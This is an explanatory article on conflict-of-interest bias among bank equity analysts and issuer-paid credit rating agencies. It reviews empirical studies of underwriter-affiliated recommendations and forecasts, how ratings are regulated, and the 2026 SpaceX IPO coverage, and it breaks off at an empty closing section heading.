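# Bias in forecasts and ratings by equity analysts and credit rating agencies paid by the firms they judge

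## Who are these forecasters, and who pays them?

An equity analyst forecasts a company's profits and advises investors whether to buy its shares. A credit rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors rely on both because few of them have the time or data to study every company they might invest in. But much of the money behind these judgments comes from the companies being judged. Many analysts work for investment banks that collect fees from the companies they write about, and most rating agencies are paid by the borrowers they rate. Economists have spent decades studying how much these ties inflate forecasts and ratings. They can compare the judgments with what happened, because companies announce their earnings every quarter and borrowers either repay their bonds or default. AI developers raise a similar problem when they forecast and assess their own systems,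 but there is a much shorter record to study.

### Analysts at banks and brokers

A sell-side analyst works at a bank or broker and publishes research for investors outside the firm. Most follow a single industry. Michaely and Womack, in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, describe how analysts in the 1990s gathered information from a company's managers, customers and suppliers, turned it into forecasts of earnings per share (profit divided by the number of shares), and presented the results to clients. The most visible part of their research is the recommendation, usually buy, hold or sell, sometimes on a five-step scale. Many analysts also publish a price target, their estimate of the share price some months later.

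Professional investors such as mutual funds and pension funds are the main audience for analysts' research, though the broker's private customers read it too. Larger clients and those who traded often heard about it first. Analysts spoke on a conference call about two hours before the New York market opened, and the broker's salespeople took notes and then phoned those clients. A small customer might learn of a changed forecast only when the printed report came in the post.

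Traditionally, clients paid commissions on their trades, and brokers provided research at no separate charge to attract those trades. On any given day, a fund would often take an idea from one broker and trade through whichever firm quoted the best price. Over a quarter or a year, however, according to Michaely and Womack, funds steered commissions towards the brokers whose research had helped them. Commissions therefore reward useful research, but they also reward research that prompts trades, which may not be useful.

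The other source of money is underwriting. When a company first sells shares to the public, in an initial public offering (IPO), it pays a bank, called the underwriter, to price and sell them. Companies also hire banks for later share sales, bond sales and mergers. In a share or bond sale, the bank's client is the issuer, the company selling the securities, which wants a high price. The same analyst writes for both the issuer and the bank's brokerage clients, who are on the buying side and want to know what the shares are worth.

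Issuers care a great deal about who the underwriter's analyst is. A newly listed company is usually obscure, and its managers believe the share price will benefit once large investors hear about it. Michaely and Womack cite surveys of chief executives and finance chiefs who took companies public in the 1990s, about 75% of whom called the quality of the research department and the reputation of its analyst key factors in choosing a lead underwriter. They also cite a *Wall Street Journal* report that AT&T gave weight to how banks' analysts had treated it when it chose a lead underwriter for the IPO of its equipment business, Lucent. A well-known and friendly analyst therefore helps a bank win the deal, and a favourable recommendation afterwards improves its chances of winning the next one. Banks also take this revenue into account when they decide analysts' bonuses and promotions.

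Some banks put the policy in writing. In 1992 the *Wall Street Journal* published an internal Morgan Stanley memo stating the aim that "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients". By the 1990s, banks were also involving analysts in investigating companies before an offering and in marketing the offering. Previously, corporate finance staff had investigated the company, and banks had assigned an analyst only after the sale.

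An analyst is affiliated when her bank has recently underwritten the covered company's securities. All other analysts who cover that company are unaffiliated, but they are not necessarily independent, because some work at rival banks that may hope to run the company's next share sale. An independent research firm has no underwriting business and is paid by its readers.

Buy-side analysts work for the fund managers who invest the money. An employer who acts on an overly optimistic forecast loses money, so these analysts have much less incentive to flatter a company. Their advice stays inside the firm, and outsiders rarely see their forecasts. Largely for this reason, *Security Analyst Independence* (Francis, Chen and colleagues, 2004), a review of the research on analysts' forecasts, covers only the sell side.

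### Rating agencies

A credit rating is a letter grade for a borrower or a particular bond. S&P and Fitch grade from AAA down to D, and Moody's grades from Aaa down to C. Bonds rated BBB− or higher (Baa3 or higher at Moody's) are "investment grade", and anything lower is "speculative grade", or junk.

Behind the letters are numerical forecasts, and the agencies do not all forecast the same quantity. S&P and Fitch grade the probability of default. Moody's grades the expected loss:

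expected loss = probability of default × share of the investment lost if default happens

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* (2010), a preliminary staff report, lists Moody's benchmarks for the expected loss on a $1 million bond over five years. The loss is less than $16 for a bond rated Aaa and less than $6,050 for one rated Baa1, three steps above junk. An Aaa rating is therefore a very bold forecast, but most investors treated the three agencies' grades as interchangeable and probably gave little thought to these figures.

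John Moody published the first ratings in 1909, in a book on American railroad bonds. Poor's, Standard Statistics and Fitch followed between 1916 and 1924, and the first two merged in 1941 to form Standard & Poor's. Investors paid for ratings by subscription for about sixty years, until the agencies switched to charging the issuer, an arrangement known as issuer-pays. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission places the change in the 1970s, while the economist Lawrence White, in slides for Competition Policy International, says it began in the late 1960s.

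One common explanation for why rating agencies began charging issuers rather than investors is the spread of photocopiers. According to Financial History (2015), cheap copying let investors who had not paid for an agency's book get the ratings from those who had. Letter grades are also very easy to pass on. An issuer, however, cannot get its own bond rated by copying another bond's rating.

Issuers also had a reason to pay the agencies, because regulators had written ratings into their rules, whatever investors thought of them. In 1931 the US bank regulator let banks carry a bond on their books at its full recorded value only if it was rated BBB or better. In 1936 it banned banks from holding bonds below investment grade (Carrier Management, 2013). In 1951 insurance regulators began requiring insurers to hold more capital against lower-rated bonds. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission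 (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, used ratings to set how much capital brokers must hold.

The SEC worried that brokers would now want high ratings on whatever they owned, and that some agency might be willing to supply them. It therefore accepted ratings only from "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations", a term it never defined, and recognised S&P, Moody's and Fitch. The Congressional Research Service (2024) sums up the approach as "we know it when we see it". The SEC admitted four more agencies over the next 25 years, but mergers had brought the number back to three by the end of 2000.

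By the 2008 crisis, the rules applied to most large American investors. Money market funds could buy only securities in the top two short-term rating categories, or unrated ones of comparable quality. Savings associations could not hold corporate bonds rated below investment grade. A 2001 rule required banks to hold five times as much capital against a mortgage-backed bond rated BBB as against one rated AAA or AA, and ten times as much against one rated BB. Private contracts added to the demand for ratings. In a 2004 survey of mostly large corporations, 87% of those with outstanding debt had at some point been obliged to maintain a particular rating. Lawrence White argues in *Markets* (2010) that regulators had in effect outsourced their judgment to three firms, so any mistakes those firms made were bound to do serious damage.

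S&P, Moody's and Fitch still dominate. The SEC (2025) counted ten recognised agencies, but these three had issued 94% of the ratings outstanding at the end of 2023 and collected 92% of the industry's revenue that year. New agencies struggle partly because many investment mandates and bond indices name the agencies whose ratings they accept.

Moody's (2026) reported $4.1 billion of revenue from its ratings business in 2025. S&P Global reported $4.37 billion for its ratings division in 2024, with 53% coming from companies outside finance and 12% from structured finance (bonds backed by pools of loans such as mortgages). In 2007, structured finance had brought in 44% and corporate borrowers 27%.

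Going back to having investors pay for ratings would not remove the conflict of interest. An agency paid by issuers may inflate a rating to keep a client, but the SEC points out that subscribers also have a financial stake in ratings. A subscriber who has bet against a bond gains from a downgrade, and one who is about to buy new bonds gets a higher yield if the rating is low. Investors also increasingly commission private ratings, and an investor that can hold less capital against a higher-rated asset wants a high rating, as the issuer does.

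### Measuring optimism

The basic measure of an analyst's optimism is the forecast error:

forecast error = (forecast earnings per share − actual earnings per share) ÷ share price

A positive value means the forecast was too high, though some researchers, including Francis and colleagues, subtract in the opposite order, so optimism is negative. Dividing by the share price makes companies of different sizes comparable. Relative optimism compares the analyst with her colleagues instead of with the outcome. It is her forecast minus the consensus, which is the mean or median of all analysts' forecasts at the time. The same subtraction works for recommendations on a numerical scale.

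Suppose four analysts cover a company whose shares cost $40. Analyst A works for the bank that took the company public last year, and the other three are unaffiliated. Their mean forecast is earnings of $2.05 per share, and the company later earns $1.90.

| Analyst | Forecast | Error in dollars | Error as % of price | Relative optimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (affiliated) | $2.20 | +0.30 | +0.75% | +$0.15 |
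| B | $2.02 | +0.12 | +0.30% | −$0.03 |
| C | $2.00 | +0.10 | +0.25% | −$0.05 |
| D | $1.98 | +0.08 | +0.20% | −$0.07 |

All four were too optimistic, but this by itself is not a sign of a conflict of interest. A strike may have hit the company after they published. Analysts may also be slow to absorb bad news, which is a failing but not corruption. If analysts publish only on companies they like, the published forecasts will be too high on average even when every one is sincere. A few companies with disastrous years can also raise the mean error by themselves.

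The gap between A and the others is better evidence. They judged the same company over the same period, so whatever happened to the company happened to all four forecasts. If the strike had been worse and earnings had come in at $1.50, every error in the table would grow by 40 cents, while A would still be 15 cents above the consensus. (She is 20 cents above the average of the other three. The consensus includes her own forecast, which hides part of the gap.)

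This still doesn't prove that a conflict of interest swayed A. The company may have hired A's bank because A already admired it, in which case she is biased in the statistical sense but honest. Or A may know more, since underwriters investigate a company closely before they sell its shares. Michaely and Womack treat this superior information as the main rival to the conflict-of-interest explanation. Later results can distinguish the two, because a better-informed analyst should be right more often, not just more optimistic.

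Ratings are harder to score because a single AAA bond could default through bad luck. Researchers need to study many bonds, or compare the ratings that two agencies paid by different parties give the same bond.

### What holds bias back

Reputation is the oldest restraint on bias. Fund managers stop listening to analysts whose recommendations lose money, and agencies can't sell ratings that mean nothing. White's slides for Competition Policy International give another reason why issuer-pays caused little trouble before 2000: the agencies had thousands of corporate and government clients, so a single unhappy client presumably couldn't do them much harm.

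Competition does not reliably limit bias. When several analysts cover a company, readers can see whose forecasts differ from the rest. But rating agencies compete for the issuer's business, which encourages rating shopping, in which an issuer collects several preliminary ratings and buys only the most favourable.

The law mostly regulates conduct. Since April 2003, American analysts have had to certify that their reports reflect what they believe. SEC rules bar a rating agency's sales staff from taking part in ratings, and bar its analysts from rating a company whose securities they own. An agency also may not rate a client that supplied 10% or more of its revenue in the previous year. The SEC has temporarily exempted one agency, KBRA, from that limit, but in March 2026 it refused to exempt the much smaller Egan-Jones, which had received an unusually large order from a single client, according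 to Bloomberg Law's *Egan-Jones Criticizes SEC Over Client Concentration Limits* (2026).

The SEC may not regulate the substance of a rating. The agencies call their ratings "opinions", and White suspects they chose the word because it sounds like something the First Amendment would protect.

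## Do underwriters' analysts favour the companies their banks take public?

Underwriters' analysts favour their banks' clients in their recommendations, and probably a little in their long-term growth forecasts. Most studies find no such bias in their forecasts of next year's earnings. The best-known evidence comes from IPOs, where the bank has just earned a large fee and the company has almost no public history. In the early 1990s, American rules barred underwriting banks from publishing opinions on a company's value for 25 days after its IPO. Analysts at other firms could publish during this "quiet period" but usually waited too, so both groups tended to start covering a company at about the same time. This makes the two groups easier to compare.

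### The IPOs of 1990 and 1991

Michaely and Womack took 391 American IPOs from 1990 and 1991, each worth at least $5 million, and searched a database of brokers' daily comments for recommendations in the year after each IPO. Nearly half of the companies, mostly the smallest, received none. The other 200 received 360 new or changed recommendations, of which 214 were new buys. Lead underwriters' analysts issued 112 of these buys and analysts at other firms issued 102. Only three of the 360 were sells, none from a lead underwriter. Lead underwriters' analysts also issued buys sooner, with 75 in the first two months against 50 from analysts at other firms.

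The study treats only the lead underwriter as affiliated, because the lead bank investigates the company, sets the price and supports the shares afterwards. It counts junior members of the selling group as unaffiliated, even though they also earned fees from the sale, so it probably understates the gap.

To judge the recommendations, Michaely and Womack measured how each share did against companies of similar market value:

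excess return = return on the share − return on companies of similar size

| Period | Lead underwriter's buys | Other analysts' buys | t-statistic of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 trading days before the recommendation | −1.6% | +4.1% | 2.36 |
| Three days around it | +2.7% | +4.4% | 1.55 |
| Through three months after it | +3.6% | +12.5% | 2.43 |
| Through twelve months after it | −5.3% | +13.1% | 2.29 |

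(The t-statistic is the gap divided by its margin of statistical error. By convention, researchers take a value above about 2 as unlikely to be chance.)

Shares recommended by lead underwriters' analysts had been falling before the recommendation, while those recommended by other analysts had been rising. About 60% of the lead underwriters' picks had fallen over the previous 30 days, compared with 34% of the others. This is what one would expect if underwriters' analysts recommend clients' shares to support the price when it is falling.

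Investors reacted less to the underwriters' buys, but the gap of 1.7 percentage points over those three days could easily be due to chance. It grows to 2.8 points after allowing for the company's size and the timing of the recommendation, but is still only weakly significant. If investors discounted the underwriters' advice, they did not discount it nearly enough. Over the next twelve months, the underwriters' picks did 18.4 points worse than other analysts' picks, or 15.5 points worse after allowing for size, timing and industry. A few big winners don't explain the gap, since the median pick returned −11.6% for underwriters and +3.5% for other analysts.

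Michaely and Womack also sorted the companies by who had recommended them. The 63 companies that only their own underwriter recommended had a median excess return of −51.9% over two years, compared with +23.1% for the 44 that only outsiders recommended. These figures are weaker evidence than the twelve-month figures in the table. The two years start at the IPO, so if outsiders waited for a share to rise before recommending it, the return includes that earlier rise. Investors also couldn't have traded on this grouping, because it takes a year to find out who will recommend each company.

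Of the 391 companies in the sample, 279 went public in 1991, so the same market swings must have affected many of their shares. The t-statistics nevertheless treat every recommendation as independent, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

### The same brokers, on clients and non-clients

To check whether the firms that underwrite the most IPOs simply employ worse stock-pickers, Michaely and Womack compared two groups of buy recommendations from each of 14 leading brokers: those for companies the broker had taken public and those for companies other banks had taken public. At 12 of the 14 brokers, the second group had the higher average excess return over one year. If each broker's advice were equally good on both groups, a result at least this lopsided in that direction would occur less than 1% of the time.

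Differences in skill between brokers can't explain this, because the same research departments gave worse advice about their own clients than about other companies. It is also hard to attribute to one or two rogue banks. But the analysts may still have been sincere, since companies may hire whichever bank thinks most highly of them, leaving each bank with the clients it overrates.

### Recommendations, growth forecasts and earnings forecasts

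Analysts publish more than recommendations, and the evidence of bias is stronger for some of what they publish than for the rest. The clearest comparison comes from *Underwriting relationships, analysts’ earnings forecasts and investment recommendations* (Lin and McNichols, 1998), which studied 2,400 "seasoned" offerings from 1989 to 1994, in which companies that were already listed sold more shares. It paired the lead underwriter's last forecast or recommendation before each sale with one that an unaffiliated analyst had issued on the same company at about the same time. Without this pairing, the study might have compared analysts who covered quite different companies.

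| What the analyst published | Pairs | Lead underwriter's analyst | Unaffiliated analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation (1 = strong buy, 5 = strong sell) | 436 | 1.74 | 2.10 |
| Five-year earnings growth forecast | 467 | 21.3% | 20.7% |
| Next year's earnings, as % of share price | 745 | 9.88% | 9.80% |
| Current year's earnings, as % of share price | 775 | 7.04% | 7.09% |

Lead underwriters' analysts rated 80% of these companies a buy or strong buy and fewer than 1% a sell or strong sell. For unaffiliated analysts, the figures were 61% and nearly 6%. The two groups' growth forecasts differ by about half a percentage point, a gap that is statistically significant for the median but only marginally so for the mean. Their earnings forecasts are practically identical.

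Dugar and Nathan (1995) had earlier found much the same split in a smaller sample. Analysts whose banks had a relationship with the company gave it more favourable recommendations, but their earnings forecasts were on average as accurate as other analysts'.

For growth forecasts, Dechow, Hutton and Sloan (2000) found a much larger gap, about four percentage points. Lin and McNichols suspect this is because the earlier study did not compare analysts covering the same companies. Underwriters' analysts may cover more small companies, which tend to grow faster, so some of the gap could reflect the companies rather than the analysts. Half a point is probably a fairer estimate of the bias. However, Dechow and her colleagues also found that shares were most overpriced after an offering when the underwriter's analysts covered them, and that investors did not seem to correct for the inflated growth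 forecasts. Even a small bias in growth forecasts can lead investors to overpay if they project it many years ahead.

The most natural explanation for why an analyst would skew a recommendation but not an earnings forecast is that anyone can check an earnings forecast within a year or so. A growth forecast takes five years to check. A recommendation usually has no stated deadline or expected return, so an analyst can always say that the market has yet to catch up. Lin and McNichols offer this explanation, but they also suggest that analysts may agree about next year's profits and sincerely disagree about the distant future. A company planning to sell shares will then prefer the bank with the more optimistic long-run view.

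The gap in recommendations also existed three years before the offering, when the future lead underwriter's analysts averaged 2.26 on the five-point scale and unaffiliated analysts averaged 2.46. It was widest in the six months before the offering, at 1.73 against 2.25, stayed almost as wide for the six months after, and then narrowed. The early gap is consistent with companies choosing banks whose analysts already like them, but about 65% of lead underwriters also lead the same company's next offering, so many of these analysts may instead have been favouring an existing client.

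Earnings forecasts can be biased too. Bessler and Stanzel (2007), in *Conflicts of Interest and Research Quality of Affiliated Analysts*, examined 12,605 earnings forecasts and 6,209 recommendations for companies that listed on Germany's Neuer Markt, a stock exchange segment that boomed and crashed around 2000. The lead underwriters' analysts were biased and inaccurate in both, and the shares they recommended did badly in the long run. Analysts at the junior underwriters and unaffiliated analysts did better. German banks combined lending, underwriting and fund management, which may have made the conflicts of interest worse. Earnings are also much harder to forecast for new companies in a bubble than for the established American ones in Lin and McNichols's sample, so overly optimistic forecasts would have stood out less.

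### Do the bank's ties make its analysts better informed?

In their defence, underwriters argue that their analysts know more than others because the bank has investigated the company. Unlike the conflict-of-interest explanation, this superior-information hypothesis predicts that investors will react more strongly to the underwriter's recommendations and that the shares it recommends will do better afterwards.

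Michaely and Womack found the opposite on both counts. Lin and McNichols's results are more favourable to the underwriters. In the year after a seasoned offering, investors reacted about equally to buy ratings from underwriters' analysts and unaffiliated analysts, and in the second year a strong buy from the lead underwriter moved the price 1.4 percentage points more than one from an unaffiliated analyst. But over three days, the share price did about 2.2 percentage points worse after a hold from the lead underwriter than after one from an unaffiliated analyst, presumably because investors guessed that the underwriter's analyst really meant sell. Over the longer term, investors who followed the lead underwriters' advice did no worse than those who followed the unaffiliated analysts.

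The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Investors have much less independent information about an IPO than about a later offering, so a misleading recommendation can do more damage. The studies also measure performance over different periods. Michaely and Womack followed every recommended share for a year, while Lin and McNichols stopped measuring when the analyst changed the recommendation or dropped coverage. An analyst who recommends a poor share in July and downgrades it in October looks better under the second method.

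The two studies also differ in which shares they compare. In the IPO study, underwriters' analysts and other analysts often recommended different companies, so the returns partly reflect which companies they chose. Lin and McNichols designed their test to compare recommendations on the same set of companies. When both groups rate the same share a buy, it adds much the same return to each group's results, so any bias shows up only where they disagree.

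The best evidence that banking ties bring real information comes from lending. Ergungor, Madureira and colleagues (2011), in *Banking Relationships and Sell-Side Research*, looked at analysts whose banks had arranged a loan to the company they covered, using forecasts from 1993 to 2004. They took each analyst's latest earnings forecast 90 days before the announcement and ranked all the analysts on that company by the size of their errors, with the most accurate ranked first. They then turned the rank into a score:

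score = 100 − 100 × (rank − 1) ÷ (number of analysts − 1)

If five analysts cover a company, the most accurate scores 100, the next 75 and the worst 0. The average is always 50, so covering a company that is hard to forecast doesn't lower an analyst's score.

Analysts at the lending banks averaged 52.3 for accuracy and the others 49.9. The advantage was between 1.7 and 2.5 points after controlling for factors such as the analyst's experience, the size of the broker and the age of the forecast. Adjusting also for how banks choose whom to lend to raised it to about 7 points, though such estimates depend heavily on the statistical model. The timing of the advantage is more persuasive than its size, because the lenders' analysts became more accurate only once the loan had begun. This suggests that they were learning something from the loan or working harder because their employer's money was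 at risk. In a separate sample, analysts at banks that had recently underwritten the company's shares had a similar advantage of 2.2 points.

But the same lenders' analysts were too optimistic in their recommendations and growth forecasts, both before and after the loan. The raw gap is small. They gave a more favourable recommendation than the median analyst 29.8% of the time, compared with 28.2% for other analysts covering the same companies. This extra optimism could be justified if the lenders' analysts knew good things that others didn't, but Ergungor and colleagues tested this and found that it was unwarranted. They used a method from Barber, Lehavy and Trueman (2007), which involves building portfolios from analysts' recommendations and measuring whether the portfolios earn excess returns.

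An analyst can have both superior information and a conflict of interest. The lenders' analysts seem to have used what they knew when readers could check the result, and favoured the client otherwise.

Other studies disagree about how much underwriting itself improves analysts' forecasts. Ergungor and colleagues cite two that found underwriters' analysts more accurate on earnings (Malloy in 2005, and Jacob and colleagues in 2008) and three that found no difference, including Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2009). Bessler and Stanzel cite Clarke and colleagues (2004), who found that analysts at large investment banks were less optimistic and more accurate than those at independent firms. That comparison between types of employer doesn't show whether analysts treat their bank's clients differently from other companies. Large banks can afford to hire better analysts, and those analysts may still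 favour the companies that pay the bank.

### SpaceX in 2026

Most of these data predate the American reforms of the early 2000s, so the gap may be smaller now. SpaceX's recent IPO gives some idea of the current pattern. Elon Musk's rocket, satellite and AI company went public on 12 June 2026 at $135 a share and raised about $86 billion, then the largest IPO in history. On 7 July, the day the quiet period ended, all four banks that led the sale began coverage with a buy or its equivalent, according to The Daily Upside's *Bulls Dominate Wall Street’s Analysis of SpaceX*. The table adds three firms that were not among the four leads. Bernstein's figures come from The Irish Times' *SpaceX wins bullish recommendations from Wall Street banks* (2026).

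| Firm | Role in the IPO | Rating | Price target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | Lead bank | Buy or equivalent | $205 |
| JPMorgan | Lead bank | Buy or equivalent | $225 |
| Bank of America | Lead bank | Buy or equivalent | $235 |
| Morgan Stanley | Lead bank | Buy or equivalent | $300 |
| Bernstein | Not a lead | Outperform | $239 |
| Raymond James | Not a lead | Strong buy | $800 |
| MoffettNathanson | Not a lead | Neutral | $131 |

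The shares closed at $149.47 that day, so the lead banks' targets implied gains of 37% to 101%. MoffettNathanson, an equity research firm, expected the shares to fall and called the company's claim that its potential market was worth almost $30 trillion "absurd".

The banks had a reason to favour SpaceX. Morgan Stanley's analysts expected the company to need about $84 billion of outside capital a year from 2027 to 2034. Axios' *Why Wall Street is bullish on SpaceX* points out that SpaceX will raise most of this money through the same Wall Street firms, and that a sell rating could cost an analyst's bank many millions of dollars in fees.

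Whether the lead banks' analysts favoured SpaceX more than other analysts did depends on a single price target, Raymond James's $800. With it included, the consensus of 21 analysts was about $247. The lead banks' average was $241, which makes them slightly pessimistic by the usual measure of relative optimism. If the consensus is a simple mean of all 21 targets, the other 20 average about $219, and the lead banks look optimistic by $22. There are also very few analysts to compare them with, because nearly every large Wall Street bank took part in the sale as an underwriter.

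The ratings were also fairly close to normal. Of the analysts, 80% rated SpaceX a buy, while The Star's *SpaceX hailed as the next industrial platform* puts the share of buys across the 3,000 biggest American companies at 63%. Sell ratings were more common for SpaceX, at 10% compared with 4.2% for those companies.

Since then, the share price has been much closer to MoffettNathanson's sceptical target of $131 than to any of the lead banks' targets. finanzen.at's *SpaceX Stock Is Trading Below Its $135 IPO Price* (2026) reports that SpaceX first closed below its offer price on 16 July, recovered in August, and was trading near $134 in late November, about 10% below its close on 7 July. Most analysts have kept their buy ratings. In November the average target of 40 analysts was still $257.50, according to Aktiencheck's *SpaceX Aktie* (2026), while the research firm Morningstar put the fair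 value at $70. IBTimes Australia's *Is It a Good Time to Buy SpaceX Stock?* lists a sell rating and a $75 target from Phillip Securities.

The share price so far is a poor test of the analysts' judgment. Most of the July targets were for 12 to 18 months ahead, according to AP's *Wall Street banks are sky-high about SpaceX, but investors remain cautious* (2026), so they are not yet due. The price has also moved for reasons that have little to do with anyone's judgment of SpaceX. On 20 November, when the shares closed below $135, the Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.28%. And although the analysts have so far been too optimistic about the share price, the business had been doing better than they expected. Third-quarter revenue was $14.58 billion, against forecasts of $12.7 billion, according to a second *SpaceX Aktie* article.

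Even two years of returns would be very weak evidence of bias in recommendations of one company. In Michaely and Womack's sample, 70% of the companies that only their own underwriter recommended failed to beat the market over two years, compared with 43% of those that only outsiders recommended. That difference is far too weak a signal to show that an analyst was biased about a single share. SpaceX belongs to neither group, because both its lead banks and other firms recommended it. The 41 companies like that in the 1990–91 sample had an average two-year excess return of +33.6% and a median of −8.8%.

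## Is the optimism deliberate, sincere or a result of who chooses to publish?

Underwriters' analysts give their banks' clients better recommendations than other analysts do, but this alone doesn't show that they mean to mislead. An analyst who overrates a company may know that she is exaggerating, or she may believe what she writes. Even if every analyst is fair, the average published forecast will be too high when those with doubts don't publish. Francis and colleagues found evidence for all three explanations in their review. The cause matters because the remedies differ. Cutting the link between an analyst's pay and banking fees might stop her exaggerating, but it wouldn't change her mind if she sincerely admires the company.

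| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Deliberate distortion | An analyst's recommendation is rosier than her own earnings forecast, especially when her bank has fees at stake |
| Sincere over-optimism | Her recommendation and her forecast are both too high |
| Selective coverage | Analysts' private views are right on average but the published ones are too high, and companies that analysts drop go on to do badly |

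### Analysts who keep quiet

Suppose five analysts expect a company to earn $0.80, $0.90, $1.00, $1.10 and $1.20 a share, and it goes on to earn $1.00. Their errors cancel out, so as a group they are exactly right. Now suppose the two with the lowest forecasts stop publishing. The consensus becomes:

($1.00 + $1.10 + $1.20) ÷ 3 = $1.10

The published consensus of $1.10 is 10 cents too high, although no analyst inflated a forecast. Selective coverage can also hide a real bias. If the analyst who expects $1.10 works for the company's underwriter, she doesn't look optimistic relative to the published consensus, but her forecast would have been 10 cents above the consensus if all five analysts had published.

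McNichols and O'Brien (1997), in *Self-selection and analyst coverage*, tested whether analysts choose companies this way. Their sample included 523 analysts at 129 brokers and 3,774 companies, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *The Trouble with Good News* (1997). Return on equity, which is a year's profit divided by the shareholders' stake in the business, was higher at companies that analysts had just started covering than at those they had followed for some time. It was lower at companies they dropped, and lowest at companies that no analyst in the sample covered.

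Dropped coverage therefore predicts bad news on average, but it is less clear that analysts stop because they know something investors don't. Weak profits tend to persist, so an analyst who simply dropped companies with poor recent results would produce much the same pattern. Readers also got some warning, because analysts' final ratings on the shares they dropped were lower than their ratings on the shares they kept. But the consensus doesn't include anything an analyst learns after she stops publishing.

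*Uncovering Expected Returns* (2016) builds on this finding. It assumes that analysts with limited time strongly prefer to cover companies that perform well, and uses their coverage decisions to infer the returns they expect.

McNichols suggests that analysts want to stay on good terms with a company's managers, who supply information and may one day hire the analyst's bank. An analyst who drops a company to avoid giving it a bad rating has the same motive as one who exaggerates, even though she hasn't lied.

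Selective coverage doesn't easily explain why underwriters' analysts are more favourable than others, because underwriters' analysts can rarely stay silent. *Conflict or Credibility* (Spindler, 2006) cites an SEC study in which the underwriter's analysts covered 308 of 317 companies after their IPOs. If unaffiliated analysts with doubts say nothing, those who do publish will be unusually optimistic. This should narrow the gap between the two groups' published views, so the true difference in opinion may be larger.

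However, companies may hire banks that already admire them, and banks can be choosy too. In 1997 an analyst at Salomon, an investment bank, claimed to have turned down two deals for every one the bank had done in the past year. If most banks worked like this, their analysts would think well of the companies they accepted as clients.

### Slow downgrades

Analysts generally seem slower to report bad news than good news. McNichols and O'Brien found a median of 98 days between upgrades of a share and 127 days between downgrades. An analyst who hears something worrying may wait to see whether the next news is better, or let a rival publish first to avoid annoying the company's managers.

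O'Brien, McNichols and Lin (2005), in *Analyst Impartiality and Investment Banking Relationships*, tested whether banking ties add to the delay by measuring the time between a company's share sale and each analyst's first downgrade. They used duration models, which estimate how likely an analyst is to change a rating on a given day if she hasn't changed it yet. Analysts with banking ties to the company were slower to downgrade from buy and from hold, and significantly faster to upgrade from hold. The pattern held when they compared the same analyst's treatment of clients and non-clients, which rules out slow analysts as the explanation, and when they compared different analysts covering the same company, which rules out unusual companies.

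A company's preference for a friendly bank can explain why the bank's analyst starts with a buy rating. It less obviously explains why she is slower than other analysts to downgrade the stock. Slow downgrades do not prove bad faith, however, because an analyst who sincerely liked the company would also need more bad news than others before changing her mind.

Malmendier and Shanthikumar looked for the same delay in earnings forecasts in *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?* (2007), a working paper they later revised with data from 1993 to 2008. Affiliated analysts kept a buy or strong buy about 36 days longer than unaffiliated analysts, but updated their earnings forecasts at almost the same speed, with a difference of less than a day for forecasts above or below the consensus. If affiliated analysts kept their recommendations longer because they didn't believe the bad news, one would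 expect them to be slow to update their forecasts too.

This counts against sincere optimism, but not very strongly. Companies report results every quarter, which prompts most analysts to revise their forecasts at about the same time, whatever they think. Nothing comparable prompts them to revisit their recommendations.

### The same analyst on the same day

Malmendier and Shanthikumar's main test compares an analyst's recommendations with her earnings forecasts. An analyst who sincerely expects a company to do well should be optimistic in both. If she expects earnings above the consensus, she should also recommend the share, because share prices tend to rise when earnings beat expectations. An analyst who wants to please the company or prompt clients to trade has more reason to inflate the recommendation than the forecast, because a recommendation is harder to check.

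The study counted an analyst as affiliated if her bank had been a lead or junior underwriter of the company's IPO in the past five years, or of a later share sale in the past two. Buys and strong buys made up 63% of affiliated analysts' recommendations and 54% of unaffiliated analysts'. But affiliated analysts' forecasts of annual earnings were slightly lower, by an amount that could easily be due to chance.

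These averages might mix different kinds of analysts and companies. Malmendier and Shanthikumar therefore narrowed the sample to companies that had recently sold shares, and to analysts who were affiliated with some companies they covered and unaffiliated with others. They then paired each recommendation with the earnings forecast that the same analyst issued for the same company on the same day, using forecasts from the 80 days before the annual results. Measuring both relative to the consensus, they estimated:

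forecast optimism = a + b × recommendation optimism + c × affiliated + d × (affiliated × recommendation optimism)

"Affiliated" is 1 for an affiliated analyst and 0 otherwise. For unaffiliated analysts, b therefore gives the relationship between the two kinds of optimism, and for affiliated analysts it is b + d. (They also allowed for the year, month and day of the week.)

The estimate of b was positive but too small to distinguish from zero, so unaffiliated analysts who made more favourable recommendations perhaps also made slightly higher forecasts. But d was negative and larger in magnitude than b, so among affiliated analysts the most favourable recommendations went with the lowest forecasts. This is hard to explain if the affiliated analysts sincerely believed that the companies would do better than others expected.

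The statistical evidence is fairly weak. The estimate of d was −0.63, with a standard error of 0.35. Malmendier and Shanthikumar report p-values of 0.036 to 0.046 from a one-tailed test, which tests for an effect only in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would roughly double these, putting them above the usual cutoff of 0.05. Allowing for similarities among forecasts by the same analyst or on the same date lowered the one-tailed p-values to between 0.021 and 0.025, which would put the two-tailed values close to the cutoff.

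They also looked at who acts on the two kinds of advice, using trades on the New York Stock Exchange from 1993 to 2002. They treated trades of up to $20,000 as coming from small investors and trades above $50,000 as coming from large ones. Large investors discounted affiliated analysts' recommendations, but small investors did not. Small investors also tended to buy after an analyst revised an earnings forecast, whether the revision was up or down, while large investors responded to the direction. An inflated recommendation can therefore bring in orders from small investors with little harm to the analyst's standing with large ones, whereas an inflated forecast would gain her less and harm that standing more.

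Expectations of long-term growth don't explain affiliated analysts' favourable recommendations. An analyst can expect a bad year and still like the share because she thinks the company will grow quickly afterwards, but Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that affiliated analysts were less optimistic about long-term growth than unaffiliated ones. (Lin and McNichols had found them slightly more optimistic, in an earlier period and mostly over a shorter window around each share sale.) However, a recommendation also depends on the share price, so an analyst may expect poor earnings and modest growth and still think that investors have marked the share down too far.

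A more serious problem is that the test treats the earnings forecast as the analyst's honest view. Managers like analysts to lower their forecasts shortly before results are announced, so that the company can beat them. If affiliated analysts do managers this favour, their forecasts will be too low, and the mismatch will appear even if their recommendations are sincere. The distortion would still be deliberate, but it would be in the forecast rather than the recommendation.

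### Do the same analysts keep doing it?

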